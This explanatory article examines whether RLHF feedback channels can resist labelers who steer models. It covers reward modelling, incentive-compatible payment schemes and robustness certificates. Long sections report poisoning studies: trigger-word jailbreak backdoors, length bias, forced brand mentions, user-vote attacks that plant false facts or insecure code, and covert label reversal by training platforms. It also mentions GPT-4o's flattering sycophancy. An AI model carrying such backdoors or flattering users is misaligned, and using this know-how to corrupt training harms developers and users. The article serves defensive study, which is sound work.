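# Can feedback channels be made robust to labelers who want to steer model behavior?

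## How does human feedback train a model, and who might want to bend it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write as a program, such as whether an answer is helpful, tactful or safe. A *feedback channel* is any route by which such judgments enter a model's training. A *labeler* is anyone who supplies them, whether a paid contractor, an expert or an ordinary user. Because the judgments change the model, a labeler who cares how it behaves may have a reason to misreport what they think. *Steering* means giving feedback to change the model's behavior rather than to answer the question asked.

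Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of defence. One uses payments and voting rules that make an honest report the labeler's best choice. The other uses signals people do not choose to give, such as brain responses, gaze or skin conductance. Judging either kind requires knowing how the training works and where labelers can influence it.

### From votes to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between alternative answers and fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No labeler looks at the answers in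 that last step. The labelers' choices affect it only through the reward model, so a mistake in the reward model spreads to requests that nobody labeled.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

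Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For a single pair with many votes, the best fit makes the predicted probability equal the share of votes, so the gap equals the logarithm of the odds.

If 100 people compare A with B and 60 choose A, the estimated gap is ln(60/40) = 0.41 in favor of A. If 11 of those 60 instead vote for B against their own judgment, A has 49 votes and the gap becomes ln(49/51) = −0.04, slightly in favor of B. Eleven people can undo a lead of twenty because each switched vote takes one from A and adds one to B.

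The final step magnifies the difference. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a number β setting the penalty's strength. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the standard form of this objective. The exact solution to this objective multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. If β = 0.1 and the starting model produces A and B equally often, then with honest votes, which split 60–40 for A, the trained model gives A about 58 times as often as B. With the eleven switched votes, it gives B about one and a half times as often as A.

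In practice, optimizers stop short of the exact solution, and each pair of answers usually gets votes from only one person or a handful, so the reward model also relies on votes on similar pairs. Other people's votes on similar answers therefore work against a labeler who is trying to steer the model, but that labeler's votes also affect pairs they never saw. The next section reports experiments that measure how far a few dishonest labelers move a model.

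### Where people enter, and how far one person reaches

In paired comparison, the classic feedback channel, labelers choose the better of two responses. They may mark their choice on a scale, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", though developers often reduce it to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. Lambert says data companies deliver these labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration and expects to throw out more of the early data. A labeler who wanted to influence the model would therefore do better to label honestly at first and misreport later.

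*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of candidate replies. Other projects for the company can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). If ten thousand people do equal work, each supplies 0.01 percent of the labels, but a worker's share is larger on a narrow topic that few colleagues handle. Project Lily workers pick their own tasks from a dashboard, but they see the user's prompt only after opening one, which probably limits how well they can seek out a particular subject.

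A second channel is the *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Shan and Shao write the reward as a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. An AI judge usually does the scoring. One experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each, all curated by experts. If the weights are equal, a single criterion controls about 13 percent of the reward on its prompt. The training run made five passes over the prompts and sampled eight answers per prompt each time, so a slanted criterion from one expert would help grade about forty answers, and nobody would vote against it.

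Labelers have their work reviewed and often do not know whose model they are training. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Katya, a former journalist and content marketer who joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for Mercor, a company that sells training data. Other workers then checked the material. Managers called the buyer only "the client" and never explained the purpose. Such secrecy weakens a labeler's *outside stake*, which is whatever the labeler gains from the trained model's behavior apart from the pay. It does little against someone who wants all models to lean the same way on, say, abortion or a favorite brand.

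Ordinary users supply a third stream of feedback through thumbs-up buttons and occasional choices between two replies. Some companies train on these ratings, while others use them only to compare models. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so one person's ratings count for almost nothing. But users sign no labeling contract, and a determined person can open many accounts.

In the remaining channel, an AI system does the rating and people write its rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known example, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles. Each principle covers every prompt, whereas a rubric covers only one, so the author of a principle has more influence than anyone else in the process. Few people hold that position, though, and colleagues can read and dispute a slanted principle more easily than they can find one slanted vote among thousands.

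### Five kinds of labeler

Labels can go wrong for different reasons. A *careless* labeler clicks without reading. An *effort-saving* labeler does the least work that still earns the pay, for instance by having a chatbot write the critique. A *sincere but unrepresentative* labeler reports what they think, but their views differ from those of the people the model will serve. A *strategic* labeler has an outside stake in how the model behaves and misreports when that serves it. The last kind is *hostile or coordinated*, either a saboteur who wants the model to fail or a group that agrees on its reports in advance.

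Reviewers of OpenAI's contractors mostly try to catch people saving effort. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work. One document that Cox quotes forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, or to explain their suspicions to evaluators, since that could help them avoid detection. Two contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor told Cox that it removes an expert as soon as it confirms AI use. A company spokeswoman also said that its contractors must install time-tracking software, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Futurism.

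None of these checks would catch a person who reads every answer carefully, takes the proper time and then picks the wrong one on purpose. A contractor who had trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst output to sabotage the training. This is one anonymous account, and the contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The five kinds describe behavior more than people, since the same worker was careless in one task and hostile in another.

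The research literature also mostly addresses error rather than deliberate steering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that drift over time, and fact-checking and expert labels for fluent but wrong answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) covers distortions caused by changes in a rater's state during the work. Calibration tasks usually have clear answers, so a strategic labeler who gains nothing by lying on them can answer honestly and save false labels for contested items that have no answer key.

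Agreement thresholds also leave room for deliberate mislabeling. When OpenAI chose labelers for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. A candidate whose honest answers would match the researchers' on 90 of 100 items could reverse 15 of those answers and still reach 75 percent.

### When is influence an abuse?

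Calling any of this abuse assumes a view of what labelers are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three such views. On the *extension* view, labelers stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. On the *evidence* view, they supply information about facts or a community's beliefs and tastes, which the designers do not settle. On the *authority* view, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, and Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

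Suppose a labeler marks down every answer that reproduces offensive song lyrics, to make the model stop reproducing them. If the designers think quoting lyrics is fine, then on the extension view every such vote is an error, however sincere, and the designers may overrule it. On the evidence view, the votes are legitimate if the labeler was asked whether the answers are offensive and really finds them so, and an abuse if the labeler is pretending. On the authority view, Coyne's example of a suitable question is whether the system should be unable to produce a given output. A labeler who answers "yes" to change the model is using the question as intended, just as a voter would. Abuse would then mean taking more than one's share of influence, by voting from several accounts or buying other people's votes, and perhaps also voting tactically against one's real opinion.

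Quality control has to differ between the two roles. Comparing labelers' answers with ones the designers wrote makes sense for extension but defeats the purpose of authority, since the representatives are there partly to express disagreement with the designers. Developers do not always choose clearly between the two. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, which is extension, but their general instructions asked labelers to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeler could take this as a request for company policy, personal conviction or community standards. A developer who leaves that open will struggle to tell whether a labeler is steering the model or reading the task differently.

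Labelers may also have no stable judgment to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar material in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. By that measure, 19.9 percent of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 35.7 percent in PluriHarms. The median annotator's own rate was 56.4 percent in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms. The PRISM median is much higher than the pooled figure, possibly because people with many repeated ratings were much more consistent than those with few.

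In 44 of the PRISM cases, someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. The researchers classed 57 percent of these as *non-attitudes*, responses with no preference behind them. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed another 32 percent to preferences that people construct on the spot. This split deserves some caution, because the content of the exchange was itself a criterion for telling the two apart, and the 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. More consistent annotators also rated content as 13.2 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency does not cancel out.

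Inattention surely explains some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues found the inconsistencies even in annotators who passed attention checks. These inconsistencies make steering harder to stop in two ways. Paying annotators for honesty requires that they have a stable opinion to report, and all three ratings of "Hello" may have been honest when the person gave them. Erratic labels also make strategic labelers harder to detect, since one who contradicts themselves now and then looks like a typical labeler.

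### Three standards of robustness

"Robust" can mean at least three things for a feedback channel, and a defence may achieve one without the others.

1. **Reports are honest.** Labelers report what they actually judge, from whatever motive.
2. **No one gains by misreporting.** This concerns incentives, and the answer depends on what counts as gain. A payment scheme can make honesty the best-paid choice and still fail for a labeler whose outside stake is worth more than the pay.
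3. **The trained model stays close to what it would have been** had nobody tried to steer it. Some people may lie, so long as the lies have little effect.

Someone who decides which labelers rate which items can steer a model even when every labeler reports honestly. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated such an organizer using genuine recorded judgments of chatbot safety. The organizer used people's past judgments to predict who would call what unsafe and assigned items accordingly, while keeping everyone's workload and the gender balance of each panel fixed. In one split of the data, the trained model flagged 72.4 percent of new responses as unsafe, compared with 15.6 percent when assignments ignored past judgments. In another split, the share rose only from 0 to 5 percent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data. Each of these models was trained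 on just 312 judgments.

Conversely, the model can barely change even though some reports are dishonest. If 2 of the 60 supporters of answer A lie, for example, A still leads by 58 to 42. A developer could also remove every gain from lying and keep the model steady by throwing away all the labels, so the standards are worth meeting only in a channel that still learns from people.

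## How far can a few dishonest labelers move a model?

Researchers have measured the effect of dishonest labelers by simulation. They falsify part of a real preference dataset, train a model on it, and compare that model with one trained on the original data. They call the falsification *poisoning* and usually report it as a percentage of the labels. The number of people it would take to poison a given percentage depends on the size of the workforce. Half a percent of the labels is the work of 50 people in a workforce of 10,000, but of one or two people in a workforce of 300. Five percent is the work of 500 people in the larger workforce and 15 in the smaller one.

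### Reward models give way first

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an annotator who wants to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a request contains a secret *trigger* word. They used about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a random share of these, they added the trigger to the prompt and reversed the choice. With honest labels, a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2 scored the safer answer higher in 73 percent of test pairs. On prompts with the trigger, that figure fell to 42.5 percent when 0.5 percent of the labels (212) were false, and to 28 percent when 5 percent were false. On prompts without the trigger, it stayed near 74 percent even when a tenth of the labels were false, so a routine accuracy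 check would not have revealed the attack.

It took a larger share of false labels to corrupt the language models trained on these scores. Neither the 7-billion nor the 13-billion-parameter version became harmful in response to the trigger until about 5 percent of the labels were false. Three percent was enough when training went over the prompts twice, or when all the false labels concerned a single topic, murder. The murder-only backdoor hardly spread to other topics.

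A reward model is easier to corrupt than the language model trained with it because it only ranks two finished answers, and a small change in its scores can reverse the ranking. The language model must write a harmful answer during training before it can be rewarded for one. It rarely does so at first, the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages it, and the attacker has no part in this final stage of training. More false labels overcame this resistance partly because Rando and Tramèr reused the labelers' prompts in the final stage, which gave the model more chances to be rewarded for harm. A developer who uses new prompts in that stage would presumably be harder to attack.

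Dishonest labelers can more easily cause a change that the model can make gradually, such as writing longer answers. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reversed 5 percent of the labels in a safety dataset to favor longer answers, without changing the prompts. Their reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, then rated the longer answer higher in 50.2 percent of test pairs, up from 41.5 percent. Its accuracy on safety fell by only one point, to 69 percent. Yet the final model's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it wrote more than the honestly trained model on 73 percent of prompts. When the researchers chose less carefully which labels to reverse, it wrote more on 57 percent. The final stage of training magnified the reward model's small shift toward longer answers, because any answer can become a little longer. The share of harmful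 answers also rose, from 7.4 to 9.9 percent.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports a threshold between these two outcomes. Its attacks were meant to make models voice a chosen opinion about a particular entity. They all failed when the reward model was too weakly corrupted, and stronger corruption generally came with a larger effect on the final model.

### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Let $z$ be the model's current lean towards the answer that honest labelers prefer, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. An honest label increases the lean with strength $1-\sigma(z)$, which fades as the model comes to agree. A reversed label reduces it with strength $\sigma(z)$, which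 grows as the model comes to agree with everyone else. Reversing one label therefore changes the total push by

$$\sigma(z) + (1-\sigma(z)) = 1,$$

whatever the model has learned so far. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) derives the general form of this result for a simplified class of models. Because each reversal has a fixed effect, someone who holds the whole dataset can predict which reversals would matter most.

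Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested how much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to reverse. They used the same data as Rando and Tramèr, again with a trigger, and trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. For Llama 2, reversing the most influential 0.5 percent of labels made the model's answers about as harmful as reversing 4 percent at random. GPT-4 rated the answers' harmfulness at 3.42 and 3.43 respectively on a five-point scale.

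With random false labels, DPO needed roughly the same share as the older method. It is more fragile because carefully choosing which labels to falsify helps the attacker, whereas Rando and Tramèr gained little by picking the most harmful conversations. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that learning in two stages makes such selection less effective. But to find the influential labels, they first had to train a model on the honest data, and the list for Llama had almost no overlap with the lists for the other two models. A contractor who sees one task at a time could not do this, so the 0.5 percent figure applies better to an insider with access to the dataset than to a labeler.

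Models also differ widely in how much forged data changes their behavior. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who can rewrite answers as well as choose between them, which is more control than most labelers have. The attacker forged 3 percent of the preference pairs to make models mention a subject such as Tesla or immigration after a trigger sentence. Across the 22 models in the paper's later version, all trained with DPO, the average rise in mentions ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently safer. For one Llama model and the word "Tesla", the fitted curve implies that each additional percentage point of forged pairs roughly quadrupled the mentions. A DPO variant designed for noisy labels did hardly better than DPO itself.

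Even without a reward model, forged labels can change which responses a model prefers more than they change what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained with DPO on data in which 10 percent of the preference pairs were forged to favor hostile remarks about AI whenever the subject came up. Both models learned the preference, but it carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts.

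### Users with a vote button

Users have less control than paid labelers, since they can only write a prompt and vote on the reply. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a simulated user could do to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with only those two abilities. The user wrote prompts that made a true and a false answer about equally likely, then upvoted the false one. The researchers mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 ordinary ratings and trained the model with KTO, a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In a two-option test, the model then picked a false statement about an invented animal 65 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. With false financial news, the rate was 73 percent when 100 bad examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34 percent without them.

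Answers to open questions were much harder to corrupt. When the researchers asked what the animal was, the model went back to its earlier answer. In a preliminary run, even 5,000 bad examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was the exception, as 200 bad examples were enough to put a known security flaw into 60 percent of the model's programs. The model could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it the usual choice. Hillel and colleagues call their DPO results comparable, but the effects were far weaker, at about 11 percent on the two-option test and 5 percent on open questions.

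Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the dataset, while Rando and Tramèr thought the share mattered more than how often training repeated the false labels. Whether number or share matters more makes a great deal of difference to a large developer, because 212 false labels are 0.5 percent of 42,500 labels but 0.02 percent of a million. Neither team tested a dataset of a million labels.

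### Do honest labels drown out false ones?

The ordinary ratings in the user experiment did little to cancel the false votes, perhaps because those ratings did not concern invented animals or the day's share prices. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that honest data can make false data more effective, though it studied training on worked examples, not preference labels. In the experiment closest to dishonest labeling, the researchers trained a small digit-reading network on 500 handwritten images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". Afterwards, the network read patched images of other digits as 7 only 9.8 percent of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 percent.

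The likely reason is that the false examples always combine the patch with the digits 0 to 4, so training can link the label "7" to either. The honest examples show the same digits without the patch and with other labels, which leaves the patch as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which the trained system picks up a fraction

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

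of the false behavior when the trigger is present. Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of false and honest examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the honest examples resemble the false ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 false examples alone give $L$ = 0.03. Adding 100,000 honest examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76. In an experiment of that size, the share of a language model's replies in German to prompts with the trigger, the name Michael, went from 0 to 72 percent.

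It is still unclear whether preference training behaves this way. In other experiments that Clarke and colleagues review, honest data weakened the poison or made no difference. If the effect also occurs in preference training, it would help a labeler who lies on one subject while other labelers answer honestly on similar ones. A developer who tested that labeler's batch by itself might also find it harmless. Honest votes on the same pairs still count directly against the dishonest labeler's votes.

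### Broad shifts and narrow ones

How many false labels a change needs depends largely on how many honest labels oppose it. To make a model more harmful in general, with no trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25 percent of the labels even when they picked the most influential ones, and 50 percent when they picked at random. Nearly every honest label in a safety dataset opposes that change. Wang and colleagues needed only 5 percent to make answers longer, an equally broad change, because the labelers were judging safety, not length. The direction of an opinion may also matter, since *Best-of-Venom* reports that favorable views of a chosen entity were generally easier to implant than unfavorable ones.

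Narrow changes to a model's behavior usually take fewer false labels because few honest labels bear on the same behavior. A labeler who cannot add a secret word to prompts can use an ordinary topic or phrase as the trigger instead. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained a model to give longer answers to questions beginning with "How". It wrote more than a model trained on honest labels on 70 percent of those questions and 54 percent of other prompts.

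Narrow changes are also harder to notice. A developer who tracks answer length will see it grow by a third, but in *PoisonBench* most models' behavior changed by less than 2 percent when the trigger was absent. Filters that look for unusual training data have helped little so far. Pathmanathan and colleagues discarded the 10 percent of examples that their model fitted worst, but most of the false labels remained. To find a narrow change, a developer has to guess its subject and test for it.

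All these attacks were simulated, and none of the studies documents a case in which labelers or users deliberately steered a commercial model. The closest is the anonymous contractor's account of sabotage. In discussing the risks of learning from users, Hillel and colleagues mention the sycophancy, or excessive flattery, that OpenAI disclosed in GPT-4o in 2025, but users can cause that by voting sincerely for what pleases them. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence of safety. A broad change would probably attract attention and an investigation, but a narrow one could easily avoid both, and outsiders can rarely inspect a company's preference data.

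### What a certificate guarantees

An experiment measures the damage from one method of attack, and a cleverer attacker might do more. Theory does not settle how many false labels an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need many. It also cites an attack method that needs to reverse only a small, well-chosen set of existing labels.

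A *certificate* is a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack that obeys stated conditions. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated such limits for an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts. They assume that each new training example is false with a fixed probability and that false examples stay within a permitted range. Let $\theta$ be the model's current settings, $\theta'$ its settings after the next update, $z$ the attacker's example and $\ell(\theta)$ the damage. For any suitable function $\lambda$, the long-run average damage is at most

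$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\ \big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\big\}.$$

The limit holds because the gains and losses in $\lambda$ cancel out over many updates, leaving only the average of $\ell$. The practical problem is to find a $\lambda$ that makes the limit low enough to be useful.

Bose and colleagues tried this on HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Some training settings left the reward model much more vulnerable than others, as measured by both simulated attacks and the certified limit. A developer could therefore use the limit to choose safer settings in advance, though these usually lower accuracy on honest data.

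Their reward model, however, was only a weighted sum of text features from BERT, an older language model, and they leave deep networks to future work. The guarantee also covers only the reward model, and it no longer holds if more labels are false than the developer assumed. It limits only the kind of damage the developer chose to measure, so a low limit on average error would still allow large errors on one small subject.

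### When the platform reverses the labels

People other than labelers can also falsify labels. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) imagined a developer who loads preference data into training software that secretly reverses the choices on one subject. About a quarter of their 6,192 comparisons contained hate speech. When the software reversed all of these, the accuracy of a reward model based on DistilBERT, a small language model, fell from 65.7 to 59.1 percent, and the accuracy of one based on GPT-2 fell from 66.7 to 63.4 percent. They then trained three sizes of GPT-2 on the corrupted scores and graded the results with an uncorrupted reward model. The grades shifted noticeably even when the software had reversed only a quarter of the hate-speech comparisons, or about 6 percent of all the data. The shifts varied across models, all of which had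 fewer than a billion parameters, so the experiment shows that such an attack can work but not how well it would work on a modern system.

This attack can work even if every labeler is honest and careful. Paying them differently would not prevent it, because the reversal happens after they have finished. A company that sells labels could do the same before delivering them. A buyer could guard against that by checking a sample of the delivered labels with the people who made them, and against dishonest software by repeating part of the training with a different program.

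## Can payments make labelers honest when there is no answer key?

A developer who knows the right answers can pay labelers for getting them right, but most preference labels record opinions and have no right answer. For such cases, *peer prediction* schemes base a labeler's pay on how their report relates statistically to other labelers' reports. The theorems behind these schemes assume that labelers want as much money as possible and do not care how the trained model behaves, so the theorems do not cover labelers with a stake in the model's behavior.

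### Why paying for agreement goes wrong

The obvious scheme is to pay a labeler whenever a colleague gives the same label. Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer answer A to answer B, and everyone knows it. A labeler who prefers B then earns the payment 40 percent of the time by voting honestly and 60 percent of the time by voting for A. If labelers vote to maximize their pay, the recorded vote moves from 60–40 towards unanimity, and the reward model learns a far larger gap between the two answers than labelers' real opinions support.

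Labelers can face the same temptation without knowing how opinion divides. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example about product reviews. Half of all products are good and half are poor. Reviewers have a pleasant experience with 85 percent of good products and 45 percent of poor ones, so 65 percent of experiences are pleasant overall. For a reviewer who had an unpleasant experience, the chance that the next reviewer had a pleasant one is

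$$\frac{0.5\times0.15\times0.85+0.5\times0.55\times0.45}{0.35}\approx 0.54.$$

A reviewer who is paid for matching the next review has an incentive to praise a product they disliked, because their bad experience might just have been bad luck.

### Paying for a forecast

Miller and colleagues solve this by treating each review as a forecast of another review. Their scheme has three steps.

1. The reviewer reports "pleasant" or "unpleasant" and nothing else.
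2. A central office turns the report into a forecast of what another reviewer will report. After "unpleasant" it forecasts a 54 percent chance of "pleasant", and after "pleasant" a 71 percent chance.
3. The office looks up what the other reviewer reported and pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that report.

The logarithm is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people expect the highest score from the forecast that matches their beliefs. A reviewer who had an unpleasant experience expects a score of 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69 from an honest report and 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75 from a false one. After a pleasant experience, the honest report has the higher expected score by a similar margin. The office can add a constant to make every payment positive, or multiply the scores to make careful work worth the effort, without changing which report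 pays best.

Honest reporting is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that if everyone else is honest, nobody can earn more by changing their own report. But it is not the only equilibrium. If all reviewers always report "pleasant", their reviews are worthless, yet in this example each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, higher than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A lone honest reviewer in that group would lose money.

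The office also has to know the percentages, which Miller and colleagues suggest estimating from past ratings. A reviewer whose beliefs differ from the office's may gain by slightly distorting their report, so Miller and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers state those beliefs, preferably before they try the product.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, works without the office knowing the percentages. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share who actually give answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and $y^r_k$ the prediction of respondent $r$. If $r$ gives answer $k$, the score is

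$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y^r_j}{\bar{x}_j},\qquad \alpha>0.$$

The sum rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The term before the sum rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted.

This favors honesty because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. In the product example, reviewers who had an unpleasant experience predict that 46 percent of people did, while the rest predict 29 percent. If the product is poor, 55 percent report an unpleasant experience and the average prediction is about 37.5 percent, so reporting one earns ln(0.55/0.375) = 0.38. If the product is good, reporting one loses 0.73. Someone who had an unpleasant experience thinks there is a 79 percent chance that the product is poor, so they expect to gain 0.15 by reporting it and lose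 0.19 by hiding it.

Prelec's guarantee requires an unlimited number of respondents, though Witkowski and Parkes adapted the idea to small groups in 2012. The method suits surveys better than preference labeling, where each pair of answers gets only a few votes and every labeler would have to forecast how others will vote each time they cast a vote.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Because labelers do many tasks, a developer can compare two labelers' votes on unrelated items to measure how often they would agree by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013. Suppose two honest labelers agree on a shared item 70 percent of the time, and one's vote on one item matches the other's vote on an unrelated item 50 percent of the time. The developer pays $w$ when their votes on the shared item match and deducts $w$ when their votes on two unrelated items match.

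| What the two labelers do | Agreement on the shared item | Agreement on unrelated items | Average pay for the first labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 70% | 50% | 0.2w |
| The first always gives the same answer | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The first inverts every answer | 30% | 50% | −0.2w |
| Both always give the same answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both invert every answer | 70% | 50% | 0.2w |

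Labelers who always report the same thing now earn nothing, even if everyone does it. If they all agree to reverse their answers, however, they still earn as much as they would by being honest, and no payment scheme can prevent that without outside knowledge of what people tend to think. A developer could detect the reversal by including a few test items with obvious answers.

The payments are noisy. If the two comparisons are independent, an honest labeler gains $w$ on 35 percent of items, loses $w$ on 15 percent and gets nothing on the rest. Over 100 items, an honest labeler earns $20w$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $7w$, so a labeler who always gives the same answer would rarely earn more.

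For ratings with more than two levels, the developer needs a looser definition of agreement. The *correlated agreement* mechanism, which Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016, counts two ratings as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than they would by chance. On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 might therefore count as agreement.

### Payments for comparisons

These schemes treat items as interchangeable. Comparisons are not, because votes on A against B, B against C and A against C depend on one another. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base a payment on that dependence. One labeler compares A with B. The developer then finds a third answer, C, which one colleague has compared with B and another colleague with A. Let $s_i=1$ if the labeler prefers A to B, $s_j=1$ if a colleague prefers C to B, and $s_k=1$ if the other colleague prefers C to A,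 with −1 for the opposite votes. The labeler receives

$$s_i s_j - s_i s_k.$$

If the colleagues' votes place C between A and B, they imply an order for A and B. The labeler gains 2 for voting with that order and loses 2 for voting against it. If C beats both answers or loses to both, the payment is zero. So the labeler loses money only when their vote creates a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

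Labelers can expect to earn more by answering honestly if someone who prefers A to B can expect others to favor C over B more often than C over A. Chen and colleagues derive this condition from *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if most votes favor A over B and most favor B over C, the majority for A over C is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry formula satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if A beats B and B beats C with 60 percent of the vote each, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A beats C with 69 percent.

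They also assume that no answer is favored before anyone reads it, and that all labelers' votes reflect one underlying ranking plus noise. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. A developer may need up to six times as many comparisons to ensure that the connecting votes exist.

A single underlying ranking is plausible for the quality of a chatbot's answers but not for divisive subjects. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want stability and a low price. If a person from one group is paid based on the answers of two people from the other, that person may earn more by misreporting. On a contested political question, people who sincerely hold a minority view could face the same pressure to conform as if they were paid simply for agreeing with others.

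The researchers tested the payments on two datasets of real preferences. In the first, 249 Japanese women had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The women were chosen to be similar in age and region of upbringing, to limit violations of transitivity. More than 75 percent of them would have received a positive average payment for votes that matched their rankings, compared with about half when everyone voted at random. The second dataset covered 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. Here the researchers used a variant of the payments that rewards matching a friend's answer and penalizes matching a stranger's. When the question was whether someone listened to Lady Gaga, honest answers earned 0.37 on average and random answers almost nothing.

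In both datasets, a single person who switched to random answers while everyone else stayed honest would also have earned less. But no one in either dataset was working for these payments, and random answering was the only dishonest strategy tested. The results show that the scheme can distinguish real preferences from random clicking, but not how people would respond to the payments.

### What has to be true

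Miller and colleagues' scheme requires the developer and the labelers to share a *common prior*, meaning that before anyone sees the item, they hold the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Prelec's version still requires this of the respondents. Multi-task payments rely on data instead, so each labeler must judge many similar items, and some items must go to more than one labeler. A developer could limit the cost by giving only a secret sample of items to multiple labelers, but it would have to pay more for those items to create the same incentive.

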